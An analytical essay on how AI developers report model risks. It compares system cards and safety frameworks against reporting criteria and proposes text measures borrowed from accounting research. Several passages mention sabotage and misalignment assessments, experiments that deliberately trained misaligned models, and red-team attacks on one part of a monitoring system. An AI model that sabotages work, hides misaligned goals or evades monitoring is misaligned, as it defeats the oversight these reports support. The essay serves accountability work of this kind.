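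Taken together, the tests in these reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single test came close to that number. OpenAI's best-reported test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. OpenAI's reporting was also inconsistent within one document, where another test met only 8 of 22.

No report satisfied the remaining seven. None included an example question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would have changed the developer's conclusion. For example, Anthropic reported a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge without showing one, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. The EU Code now requires something close to the missing conditions under "Reasons for proceeding". Developers may have had good reasons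 for some of these omissions, including security, but one partly redacted question would reveal little sensitive information.

These reports are now well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed, so their grades are better evidence of which fields developers leave out when nobody requires them than of how any company reports today.

### One virology score, before and after

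In the o3 report, OpenAI stated that o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find problems in laboratory procedures. Without more detail, readers can learn almost nothing from this score, because 59% could be excellent or poor.

OpenAI reported that its earlier model o1 also scored 59%. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better at virology than a model already in use, and feel somewhat reassured.

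OpenAI disclosed that it used multiple-choice questions with a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct option. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The models may have tied on the easier version because they were near the highest score it could usefully measure. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI couldn't have explained how its method differed from it. But OpenAI could have warned that the easier format might hide an improvement.

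Human experts scored 22.1% on the harder version, about half of o3's score. That 22.1% isn't comparable to OpenAI's 59%, which comes from an easier version. Reed and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they add human scores to Google's results, though they note the mismatch.

Readers also need the number of questions to judge whether the gap between 44% and 35% could be chance. If each model answered $n$ independent questions, the standard error of the difference would be roughly:

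$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.44 \times 0.56}{n} + \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{n}}$$

With 100 questions, this is about 6.9 percentage points, so a 9-point gap could easily be luck. With 400 questions, it is about 3.4 points, and luck is an unlikely explanation. Both models answered the same questions, so a careful analyst would compare them question by question and could probably be more certain than this.

A reader who knows the format, the retest, the baseline and the number of questions can go from "no change" to being fairly confident that o3 was better than o1 at a task where both already beat experts. Whether that would help a novice make a weapon is a separate question, which STREAM asks developers to address when they describe the threat.

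### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The largest exercise of this kind examined policies, not reports on particular systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion (780 pairs in all), it published a score, quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement.

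The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues think low scores may be natural for such a young field. The gap between the companies' scores and 54% is harder to excuse, because at least one company had already published each of the commitments needed to close it.

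METR's count of common elements didn't distinguish the companies on safeguards or accountability, but finer criteria did. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, which supports the complaint that generic documents tend to leave out the risk owner. For major steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", so an outsider couldn't show that they had broken a commitment.

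Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Someone who read only the new version could not tell that the commitments had changed. Requiring a change log would fix this with little extra work.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge most of the scores' limits. They graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the grading involved judgement. A company may also do more or less than it writes down, so the study does not show that Anthropic's deployments are four times as safe as Cohere's, or safer at all. Since the grading, Anthropic has rewritten its policy and OpenAI has published an additional one. A high score also would not show that a company's next system card will be specific.

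### Does a checklist produce boilerplate?

The objection that templates encourage copying also applies to required fields, since a developer may fill them with whatever text is safest. Developers don't have to write that text themselves, because anyone may copy METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU Code and combines sample wording with placeholders.

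OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company announced on 28 May, is a fair test of the objection. OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how its practices align with emerging legal requirements. It serves as the company's safety framework under California's law and as the public summary of the framework it must have under the EU Code. The table sorts some of its passages by whether another developer could publish them and by what would show that OpenAI hadn't followed them.

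| Passage | Could another developer publish it? | What would show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI builds "for safety at every step" | Any could | Nothing |
| It "may" seek input from external experts | Any could | Nothing, since it could seek none and keep its word |
| It implements appropriate safeguards | Any could | Little, unless someone defines "appropriate" |
| It publishes a log of material changes to the framework within 30 days | Any large developer under California's law could | A material change with no log after 30 days |
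| A model reaches the second tier for chemical and biological risk if it helps novices create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Only one that chose the same baseline | A study showing such help from a model that OpenAI had put in the first tier |
| The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees these risks for EU purposes | No | Board records, which outsiders can't see |

The passage on safeguards supports the objection. Signatories of the Code promise to implement "appropriate safety mitigations", "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". OpenAI describes its own safeguards by repeating both phrases, which any signatory could do. The Code also requires safeguards to be robust under adversarial pressure, such as attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, but OpenAI's sentence omits this.

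Some copying helps readers. OpenAI's definition of cyber risk is almost identical to the one in the Code, so readers can be sure that two companies using that definition mean the same thing by it, and can compare their reports. But if two companies give the same description of their safeguards, that is a sign that neither has described its own safeguards.

The passage on 2021 tools shows how specific a general policy can be. Because OpenAI fixed the baseline at a date, the standard doesn't loosen as competitors' chatbots improve, as it could under a measure of marginal risk. The tiers still contain vague terms. For instance, one of the two ways a model can reach the top tier for cyber risk is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems without human help, and OpenAI doesn't specify how many.

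The 30-day promise fails the substitution test because it would hold for many companies. But anyone can check the dates to see whether it was kept, which is good enough for a policy.

Standard requirements also help readers see what OpenAI left out. The Code requires developers to define measurable risk tiers for harmful manipulation, meaning the use of models to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI defines tiers for the other three risks the Code names but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. The full version sent to the AI Office may contain more. Without the requirement, few readers of the public version would notice the omission.

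The wording also differs in small ways. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition mentions more than 50 deaths or the same financial loss, but not injuries. Because it introduces these figures with "including", a reader can't tell whether an event that injured 200 people and killed nobody would count. OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models, whereas the Code requires an updated report every six months unless an exception applies.

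The framework has at least one mistake, a promise of "27/7/365" incident response. This typing error is much less worrying than a reference to walruses in the Gulf of Mexico, but it suggests that nobody read that line closely.

So the objection holds for only some fields. A developer can fill in a field about its approach to safeguards by repeating the question, but it can't do that when the field requires five random transcripts, the number of test questions or the score that would have changed its conclusion. Most of the generic passages in OpenAI's framework answer broad questions like the one about safeguards, partly because a public summary of a policy contains few specific ones. The remedy is to write fields that require specific details, and STREAM shows that this is possible for at least one type of test.

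Standard reports need fields for developers' choices as well as their results. Martino Lena argues that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Suppose two developers both report that further effort brought no improvement in a model's hacking score, but one stopped after two days without progress and the other after six weeks. Both would give the same answer in a field for results alone, so a reader would need a separate field for the stopping rule to tell them apart.

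## The case for measuring the text

Grading documents by hand, as Reed and colleagues and Stelling and colleagues did, is slow. Accounting researchers face the same problem with tens of thousands of company annual reports. Critics have long complained that these reports are full of boilerplate, standard wording that tells readers little about the company, so researchers have written programs to measure it.

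Three existing measures could work on AI safety documents: the share of the text that relies on phrases most other companies also use, the density of names, dates and quantities, and the amount of rewording since the previous report. By these standards, a report is generic if it scores high on the first measure and low on the other two, even if its argument is good.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required public companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports since 2005. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) describes how an SEC reviewer objected to a note by the building-materials supplier Eagle Materials about its pension assets. He called the note "too broad and generic" and couldn't see why the risk would be unique to that company. In effect, he was applying the substitution test to one note, and a program can do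 something similar for every sentence in every report.

### How the measures work

Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, look for runs of four words, because different authors rarely produce the same run by chance, even when they write about the same subject. The appendix to Lang and Stice-Lawrence's 2014 manuscript of the paper gives the procedure:

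1. List every run of four consecutive words within a sentence, and count how many documents from the same country contain it.
2. Pick out the phrases that appear in at least 60% of those documents.
3. Mark each sentence that contains one of these phrases, but leave out sentences with a phrase found in more than 80% of the documents. Phrases that common are mostly legal requirements or harmless expressions like "as a result of".
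4. Divide the number of words in the marked sentences by the number of words in the document.

Hope and colleagues' measure, which they call Specificity, is simpler:

$$\text{Specificity} = \frac{\text{number of specific items}}{\text{number of words}}$$

A language-processing program finds the specific items in the text, which are names of people, places and organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates. To check the measure, Hope and colleagues asked accounting students to rate the specificity of 95 risk sections. The correlation between the students' ratings and the program's scores was 0.51, so the scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

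Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, measured how much companies reworded the section of the annual report in which managers discuss the year's results. The calculation turns each version into a list of word counts, $a$ and $b$, and compares the two lists:

$$\text{change} = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies each word's count in one version by its count in the other and adds up the results. Each term in the denominator is the square root of the sum of one version's squared counts. The fraction, called cosine similarity, is 1 if the two versions use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Brown and Tucker also gave very common words less weight and corrected for length, since long documents are more likely to share words. The example below omits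 both adjustments.

Suppose an AI developer publishes these two sentences in May:

> We have implemented a range of safeguards to reduce the risk of misuse.

> In May 2026, the public app's filter blocked 94% of 300 test requests for weapons advice.

In August, it reprints the first sentence unchanged and revises the second:

> In August 2026, the public app's filter blocked 61% of 300 test requests for weapons advice.

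Suppose also that twelve developers publish such reports, eight of them (67%) use the phrase "to reduce the risk", and no other four-word phrase in these sentences is common.

| Sentence | Boilerplate | Specificity | Change since May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of safeguards | 13/13 = 100% | 0/13 = 0 | 0 |
| Filter, May version | 0/16 = 0% | 2/16 = 0.125 | – |
| Filter, August version | 0/16 = 0% | 2/16 = 0.125 | 1 − 14/16 = 0.125 |

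If the May report contained only these two sentences, its boilerplate score would be 13/29, or 45%. The two specific items in the filter sentence are the date and the percentage. The number of test requests doesn't count, because plain numbers aren't in any of the categories, although readers need it to judge the result. For the last column, the two versions of the filter sentence each have 16 distinct words and share 14.

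The sentence about a range of safeguards scores as the least informative on all three measures, and a careful reader would agree. But the scores barely reflect how much worse the filter became. In May, 18 of the 300 dangerous requests got through, and in August 117 did. The specificity score is the same for both months, and the change score is low. If the developer had kept the May result and only replaced "In", "blocked" and "advice" with "During", "stopped" and "help", the versions would have shared only 13 words and the change score would have been higher, at 0.19. Lang and Stice-Lawrence use a version of cosine similarity that keeps only words from a business dictionary, so the fall in the share of requests blocked, from 94% to 61%, would not affect it at all.

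### What happened in the stock market

The main argument for these measures is that researchers have checked them against the behavior of actual readers, in this case investors and financial analysts. Nobody has managed to do this for most other ways of judging a document.

Lang and Stice-Lawrence studied 87,608 English-language annual reports from more than 15,000 companies outside the United States, covering 1998 to 2011. On average, boilerplate sentences made up 7% of the text. They combined the boilerplate score with a measure of how hard the text was to read, because the two tended to rise together. When a company's combined score rose by one point, its share price stayed unchanged on an extra 2.2% of trading days, compared with an average of 28%, which suggests that fewer people were trading the shares. The company also had about 0.5 fewer analysts following it, compared with an average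 of 5.4, and mutual funds held 0.8 percentage points less of its shares. Boilerplate accounted for most of the association. The combined scale has no natural unit, so the direction of these results is easier to interpret than their size. Lang and Stice-Lawrence are hesitant to claim that boilerplate caused them.

There is better evidence about what reduces boilerplate. When many countries made companies adopt international accounting standards in 2005, those companies' boilerplate share fell by about 0.6 percentage points relative to companies that didn't switch. This somewhat supports the case for standard reporting requirements, because the accounting standards demanded much more detail on particular subjects.

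Specific text had a small but measurable effect on share prices. Hope and colleagues examined 14,865 annual reports that American companies filed between 2006 and 2011. In the three days around a filing, the share price typically moved by about 4%, up or down, after allowing for the wider market. When a company's risk section was one standard deviation more specific, the move was 0.08 percentage points larger. Sums of money and dates contributed most, while names on their own had no clear effect.

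Hope and colleagues tested whether companies that write specifically are simply the kind whose shares move a lot. They used each company's 2006 specificity score to predict its price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required risk sections. The score didn't predict those movements, so the text itself probably mattered.

Their results for analysts are more relevant to safety. Morgan Stanley requires its analysts to value each company under a good, a normal and a bad scenario. If analysts understand a company's risks, the gap between the good and bad values should be wider when the price later ends up far from the normal value. Hope and colleagues found this pattern among the fifth of companies with the most specific text, but not among the fifth with the least specific. Specific text seems to have helped experts judge how uncertain to be, and safety readers want the same help from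 a risk report. The sample was small, though, with 627 observations from one bank.

Rewording was informative too. According to Brown and Tucker, companies that had been through larger economic changes revised their discussions more. Share prices responded more to heavily revised reports, but analysts' earnings forecasts did not. Over the decade they studied, the discussions grew longer, companies revised them less, and the price response weakened.

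A weaker response from investors doesn't prove that there was less to learn. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) argue that investors were missing important changes in company filings. For example, the annual reports of the data-storage company NetApp had been very similar from year to year until the wording shifted sharply in 2011. One version of their test, described in the paper's internet appendix, sorted companies into five groups by how similar their latest risk section was to the previous one, then tracked their shares for three months, starting the month after each filing. Across all versions of the test, companies that had changed their filings least outperformed those that had changed them most by up to 1.88 percentage points a month. Prices had barely moved when the filings came out, so investors took months to absorb the changes, which were mostly bad news.

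### What share prices can't show about safety

A price movement shows that investors changed their minds about a company, but not that they were right to. Investors were also estimating profits rather than harm to the public. If an AI system helped somebody start an epidemic, most of the victims would own no shares in the developer. A specific paragraph about a lawsuit could therefore move a share price more than an equally specific one about a weapons filter, even if the filter mattered far more to public safety.

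Specific wording can also affect readers in ways that don't depend on the size of the risk. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports controlled experiments in which more specific descriptions of a risk's causes made people more willing to invest, because the risk felt more knowable, while more specific descriptions of its consequences made them less willing. So an AI developer might reassure readers by explaining in detail how attackers get past its filter, and alarm them by explaining in equal detail what the attackers could do next, even though both passages would score high for specificity.

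The results are also harder to apply to AI developers, which spend heavily on research. Hope and colleagues compared companies that spent money on research and development with companies that didn't, assuming that the first group had more secrets to protect. Specific risk sections had a clear effect on prices and trading only in the second group. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for trading volume but not for prices, so it may be partly chance.

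### Why try it on AI reports, and how few there are

No published study seems to have applied these measures to AI developers' risk reports. The case for doing so rests on the accounting results and on some practical advantages.

A program can process a 200-page system card in seconds and scores every company by the same method, so a developer can't dismiss a bad score as a critic's grudge. It also compares each sentence with what other developers have actually published, whereas a person applying the substitution test has to imagine what they would write. A sentence that most developers write probably has a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the common elements in METR's count of safety frameworks.

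Comparing versions may be even more useful, since it could expose the kind of unexplained weakening that Stelling and colleagues found in safety frameworks. A program can list every altered sentence within minutes of publication, and a person can then decide which changes matter. For a reader who has only two hours for a long system card, the program could also pick out the passages that appear in no other developer's documents.

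Measuring the text will become more valuable if AI documents develop as company reports did. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, found that American annual reports grew longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013, with more boilerplate. Hope and colleagues also found that risk sections grew faster than the number of specific items in them.

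However, there are very few AI reports to compare. Lang and Stice-Lawrence chose countries with at least 1,000 annual reports in their database, while METR found only twelve companies with published safety frameworks. In a collection of twelve documents, a phrase falls between the 60% and 80% limits only if eight or nine of them contain it. Suppose one of the eight developers in the example stops using "to reduce the risk". The phrase is now in seven documents (58%), and the boilerplate score of the sentence about a range of safeguards drops from 100% to zero, even though that sentence hasn't changed. The score would also drop to zero if two more developers adopted the phrase instead, bringing the total to ten documents (83%).

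Researchers could partly solve this by using a wider collection, such as the model cards that Liang and colleagues analysed, but few of those describe systems that need risk reports. Of the other two measures, specificity requires only one document and the change score only two.

A shortage of reports also makes it harder to find out whether any of the measures work. With 50 reports, a correlation has to be at least about 0.28 to be statistically significant at the usual level. The effect of specificity on share prices was far too small to detect in a sample that size, but a correlation like the 0.51 between the program and the students would be detectable. Researchers could therefore ask safety specialists to rate the informativeness of 50 sections of system cards, without showing them the program's scores, and check whether the ratings correlate with the scores. This would be cheap and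 would test the measures on the documents and readers that matter here.

### When standard wording is necessary

Some repetition is useful, such as OpenAI's near-copy of the EU Code's definition of cyber risk, or a pass mark for Kestrel that stays the same from one version to the next. A program would count the copied definition as shared wording and the unchanged pass mark as a failure to update.

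There are also legal reasons for standard wording. *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) points out that a company's risk section may qualify as "meaningful cautionary language", which can protect its forecasts in court. Lawyers therefore have little reason to change a phrase that has worked before. But a phrase the company needs may still be useless to readers, so legal necessity doesn't always excuse it.

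Lang and Stice-Lawrence's results suggest a way to distinguish useful repetition from boilerplate. Besides measuring boilerplate, they used cosine similarity to measure how closely each report's vocabulary matched that of companies in the same industry, and they regarded a close match as a good sign. Companies whose vocabulary was closer to that of American companies tended to have more active trading and more analysts, while companies with more boilerplate tended to have less of both, plausibly because readers benefit when companies use the same terms for the same things but not when they copy whole phrases. For example, two developers are easier to compare if both write "capture-the-flag exercises" and "human baseline", but readers gain nothing if both write that they "take a comprehensive approach to managing risk".

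Before calculating the scores, researchers could remove any text copied directly from a law, a code of practice or a standard test, and exempt sentences that contain an informative number. When Lang and Stice-Lawrence did this as a check, their conclusions stayed the same. Their upper limit of 80% is a cruder remedy and could backfire with AI documents. If ten of twelve developers write that safety is at the heart of their work, that sentence no longer counts as boilerplate, even though it is among the emptiest in the collection.

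### Adding detail on demand

The companies in these studies weren't writing for a program that scored how specific they were. An AI developer whose reports get published scores would be, and it owns a tool that can rewrite a whole report overnight. It could instruct a language model to turn the sentence about a range of safeguards into this:

> On 3 March 2026, our San Francisco team put safeguards in place that make misuse less likely.

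The new sentence no longer contains "to reduce the risk", so its boilerplate score falls from 100% to zero, assuming its own phrases are uncommon. It has two specific items in 17 words, for a specificity score of 0.118, more than twice the average of 0.054 for the company risk sections that Hope and colleagues studied. It shares only "safeguards" and "misuse" with the original. The original has eleven words that occur once and one that occurs twice, so its squared counts add up to 15, and the change score is:

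$$1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{15} \times \sqrt{17}} \approx 0.87$$

Compared with the August sentence about the filter, the rewritten sentence scores almost as well on specificity, equally well on boilerplate, and much better on change. But it gives readers no more reason than the original did to believe the safeguards work.

Hope and colleagues assume that companies can withhold specific information but can't publish false or misleading information. That is a reasonable simplification for annual reports, since investors can sue, but the threat of a lawsuit does little to stop a company from adding accurate details that don't matter.

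Before language models, specific writing took effort and somebody had to find out the facts first, which is probably part of why it was informative. Suppose 80% of developers with safe deployments get a good specificity score, compared with 30% of developers with unsafe ones. A good score then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, in favour of safety. If developers with unsafe deployments start padding their reports until 75% of them score well, the ratio falls to 0.8/0.75, or about 1.07, and a good score is barely evidence of safety. A poor score also becomes less informative, as its ratio moves from 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, to 0.2/0.25, or 0.8.

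A developer can make a weakened commitment hard to find in a comparison of versions by having a language model reword the rest of the document at the same time. The program will then list the weakened commitment among hundreds of other altered sentences. A required log of material changes would protect against this better than a more sophisticated formula, because a developer that left the weakened commitment out of the log would be breaking a rule.

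Researchers could make padding harder by counting only details that would have been different if the safeguard had failed. The 61% in the August sentence would count, but the San Francisco team wouldn't. Someone who understands how the filter works would have to decide which details qualify, though, so the measure would lose much of the speed and consistency that made it attractive.

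## Must the report change when the deployment changes?

A program can measure how much a developer reworded its report, but it can't judge whether the system changed enough to need a new report. Old text is sometimes still accurate, but a sentence that was once specific can become generic if the developer reprints it regardless of how the system has changed.

Engineers who maintain safety cases want developers to trace every change through the argument and recheck each claim it affects. Others think a developer may reuse an argument as long as its conditions still hold, and that starting again for every release wastes effort. Both sides need a written list of those conditions. They mainly disagree about whether a developer must show that an unchecked claim still holds after a change, or may assume it does until something suggests otherwise.

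### Tracing a change through the argument

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (2001), Tim Kelly and John McDermid divide safety case maintenance into a damage phase and a recovery phase. In the damage phase, engineers notice that something has challenged the safety case, find the goal, context or evidence it challenges in the GSN diagram, and follow the connectors to see what else it might affect. In the recovery phase, they decide how to repair the argument and then repair it. A repair can damage another part of the argument, so they have to trace its effects too.

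A challenge to the context can spread much further than a challenge to one test result, which mostly affects the goals that the result supports. Suppose the developer of Kestrel, the imaginary assistant from the cyber template, starts letting customers retrain the model. The tests haven't changed, but the score of 9 out of 40 now describes a model that customers can alter, so the developer has to re-examine the main claim. The human apprentices' scores still hold, because they never depended on what customers could do.

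This method only follows connectors that somebody drew. If the developer never wrote down the assumption that customers couldn't retrain the model, the method won't find the claim that depended on that assumption when the deployment changes.

Carmen Cârlan and colleagues propose automating part of the work in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They borrow an idea from self-driving cars, where engineers attach measurements called safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case. When a measurement crosses its limit, the software flags the claim for review. For Kestrel, an indicator could be the highest score any outside researcher has got from the model on the 40 exercises. If somebody published a score of 14, the claim that Kestrel can't raise an analyst to apprentice level would need review that day, even if the next report wasn't due for months.

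Cârlan and colleagues still consider the first version of the argument the most important, particularly for severe risks. That seems right, since an indicator that changes only after a catastrophe can't help prevent it.

### When an old argument still applies

Checking every claim for every release would take a lot of work, and most of the checks would find nothing. Anthropic notes in its current safety framework that a developer might write one analysis for a broad category of models to avoid writing a new one for each release. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for later improvements, which serves the same purpose.

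The EU Code also allows some reuse. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed fully. Roughly, this requires that the risk scenarios haven't changed, the model scores no higher on quick benchmarks, and there is no known difference in its abilities, tools or safeguards that could raise the risk. These conditions are sensible, and a reader can ask for evidence that each is met.

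Carried-over evidence is usually worth something, but less than a fresh result. Take the invented test that safe systems pass with probability 0.9 and unsafe ones with probability 0.3, so that 84% of all systems pass. The developer ran it on the old version and wants to use the pass for the new one. Let $c$ be the chance that the change left the system's safety as it was. Otherwise, assume that the old version's result reveals nothing about the new one. The likelihood ratio is then:

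$$LR = \frac{0.9c + 0.84(1-c)}{0.3c + 0.84(1-c)}$$

If $c$ is 1, the ratio is 3, the same as for a fresh test. It falls to about 2.2 if $c$ is 0.8 and to about 1.5 if $c$ is 0.5. If there is an even chance that the old pass still applies, a reader who thought the system had a 10% chance of being unsafe should lower that only to 6.8%, compared with 3.6% after a fresh pass. The value of a carried-over result depends on the developer's reasons for thinking that the two versions are alike, so the developer should give them.

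It is hard to know how large a change can be before an old test result no longer holds. An early version of Anthropic's framework mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", meaning that test results should leave room for some growth in the model. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain weren't designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, a condition that readers would want to see rechecked.

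### Triggers and deadlines

The main rules disagree about which changes require a new document.

| Document | What triggers an update | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | The reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example after further training, new tools, new uses or a serious incident | Before a deliberate change reaches the market, otherwise within a reasonable time |
| EU Model Report for a developer's most capable models | The passage of time | At least every six months, with three exceptions |
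| California transparency report | A new or substantially modified frontier model | At or before deployment |
| California safety framework | An annual review, or a material change to the framework | 30 days after a material change |
| Anthropic's risk report | A regular schedule, with off-cycle updates on individual models | Every three to six months |
| OpenAI's Model Report | The basis for accepting the risk is "materially undermined" | After a new risk assessment, plus a decision every six months on whether to update |

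California requires a transparency report when the model changes. If a developer gave an unchanged model to thousands of new users with the filters off, it arguably wouldn't have to publish a new one. The state also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines these as things like deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developers, so a missing filter that nobody had exploited probably wouldn't count.

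The EU Code covers more, because new tools and new uses can each trigger an update. OpenAI follows the Code closely but widens one exception. Under the Code, a developer can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what it has the means to do, such as sending emails or spending money) haven't changed. OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities, and requires only that they haven't "materially" changed. But an assistant that gains access to a bank account can do more damage even if its capabilities stay the same. OpenAI would still have to update the report if it judged that a new integration materially increased the risk, so the wider exception matters only when the company underestimates that increase.

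OpenAI also says it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. Quick tests are a reasonable way to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. But the framework sets no score that would require a full assessment, so a reader can't tell what would count as a bad result.

Fixed dates prompt an update even when nobody has noticed a problem, but they can also lead to hurried work. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and said the delay had improved them. It then extended the interval to six months. A longer interval leaves time for better tests, but their results become more outdated before the next round. thezvi thought even the month between the August 2026 report's coverage date and its publication had come to seem like a long time.

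### From stronger models to weaker ones

In the section on automated research in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic analysed only Claude Opus 4.6. It reused the low-risk finding for every other model it had, on the grounds that they were generally weaker.

This assumes that a model weaker overall is also weaker at the capability that matters. The weapons tests in the same report show that this can be false for a single task. On one of two long virology tasks, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than Sonnet 4. Anthropic disclosed both reversals in notes to its results.

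For automated research, the assumption is probably safe. Replacing a team of researchers takes a wide range of skills, and a model that is slightly better at one of them would still be far from able to do it. The assumption would be riskier for a narrow ability, such as planning one step in growing a virus. The developer also has to assume that none of the weaker models has better tools or more freedom to act, because a weak model with a large budget might achieve more than a strong one limited to a chat window. The finding about Opus 4.6 rested mainly on the staff survey, so the finding about the other models is no stronger.

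The same reasoning wouldn't work for sabotage, because a less capable model can have worse goals, and a statement about its general ability wouldn't reveal them. In the sabotage part of the report, Anthropic therefore separately assessed the alignment of a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses less often and of the version of Sonnet 4.5 it supplies to the US government.

### From an older model to a newer one

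Anthropic also carried evidence in the other direction. In its table of results for known weapons, the Opus 4.6 column includes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

The group without Claude scored 25%. The group with Claude scored 63%, give or take 13 points, which is an "uplift" of 2.53 times. Anthropic's threshold was 2.8 times. But the trial used Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and Anthropic didn't run it on Opus 4.6, according to a note in the table.

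The trial doesn't show that Opus 4.6 falls short of the 2.8 threshold, though a hurried reader who sees 2.53 in the column could conclude that it does. The 2.53 is Opus 4's result, and a stronger model may reach a threshold that a weaker one missed. Even for Opus 4, the result wasn't clear. With the control group at 25%, the threshold corresponds to a score of 70%, only 7 points above Opus 4's score and well within the margin of error. Sonnet 4, released with Opus 4, scored 21 points lower than it, at 42%, so a gain of 7 points over several releases would be unremarkable.

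Anthropic didn't draw the mistaken conclusion. It requires its stronger protections for any model at least as capable as Opus 4, and says it saves these expensive trials for less capable models, where the result could decide which protections to use. The old trial is good enough for that decision, because if Anthropic couldn't rule out the need for filters on Opus 4, it should certainly put them on Opus 4.6.

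The trial does not show how much Opus 4.6 would help someone who got past the filters or never encountered them. When Anthropic published the table, it believed it had vetted everyone in the second group.

Evidence about a model's character is harder still to carry over. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that its earlier models had shown no sign of coherent dangerous goals, so a new model from a similar process probably wouldn't have them either. But Anthropic said it gave this argument less weight because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than between previous releases. It also had experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models, but these used Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic wrote that the difference in ability significantly limited its confidence that the findings would generalise.

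These caveats are informative because they give a reason specific to Mythos Preview. It would help to know how much less weight Anthropic gave the argument.

Anthropic used a similar argument in August for its newest models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the argument as assuming that the earlier models behave similarly because Anthropic trained them in similar ways, and that Anthropic would have noticed if they had been severely misaligned. Any doubt about whether Anthropic would have noticed therefore weakens the evidence from every past model.

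### Scope statements and changelogs

A reader can judge carried-over evidence only if the developer makes clear which system and period the document covers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) did this well in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, where they said that the pilot captured the risks as of summer 2025, focused on Opus 4 and discussed later models only briefly. Anthropic (2025) added in the report itself that most of the evidence ran up to 20 August, when the main draft went to reviewers. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 between that date and the report's publication ten weeks later, on 28 October. A reader in November could therefore see that the pilot offered little about the newest model.

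The February report had a much broader scope. Anthropic described it as an assessment of the company's activities as a whole, including models it used only internally. Readers need that coverage, but promising it is a far bigger commitment, because any omission is then an error, while something left out of a narrower report may simply be outside its stated scope.

Anthropic's April update on Mythos Preview left out the ways in which outside use could lead to catastrophe, because the company had given the model only to a small set of customers, not the general public. The February report had covered eight pathways to harm, including sabotage inside other AI companies and inside governments, and the April update covered six. By August, Anthropic had publicly released Fable 5, which has the same weights as the later Mythos 5, and the company's next full report covered all eight pathways again.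 Because Anthropic had explained the omission, readers could work out when it would stop being reasonable.

Anthropic revised the April update after three days, and Anthropic listed the changes in a changelog at the front:

- It narrowed some statements about future risks to failures resembling those already found in Mythos Preview.
- It replaced a reference to one specific evaluation with "our evaluations".
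- It explained that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system, and clarified which datasets they used.
- It added page numbers.

The change to the monitoring claim matters most. A reader of the original could have thought that the whole system had withstood an attack, though much of it had never faced one. Anthropic listed this correction with changes to the page numbers and didn't say whether it affected the conclusion that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". A better entry would have named the claims that relied on the monitoring test and said whether Anthropic was still as confident in them.

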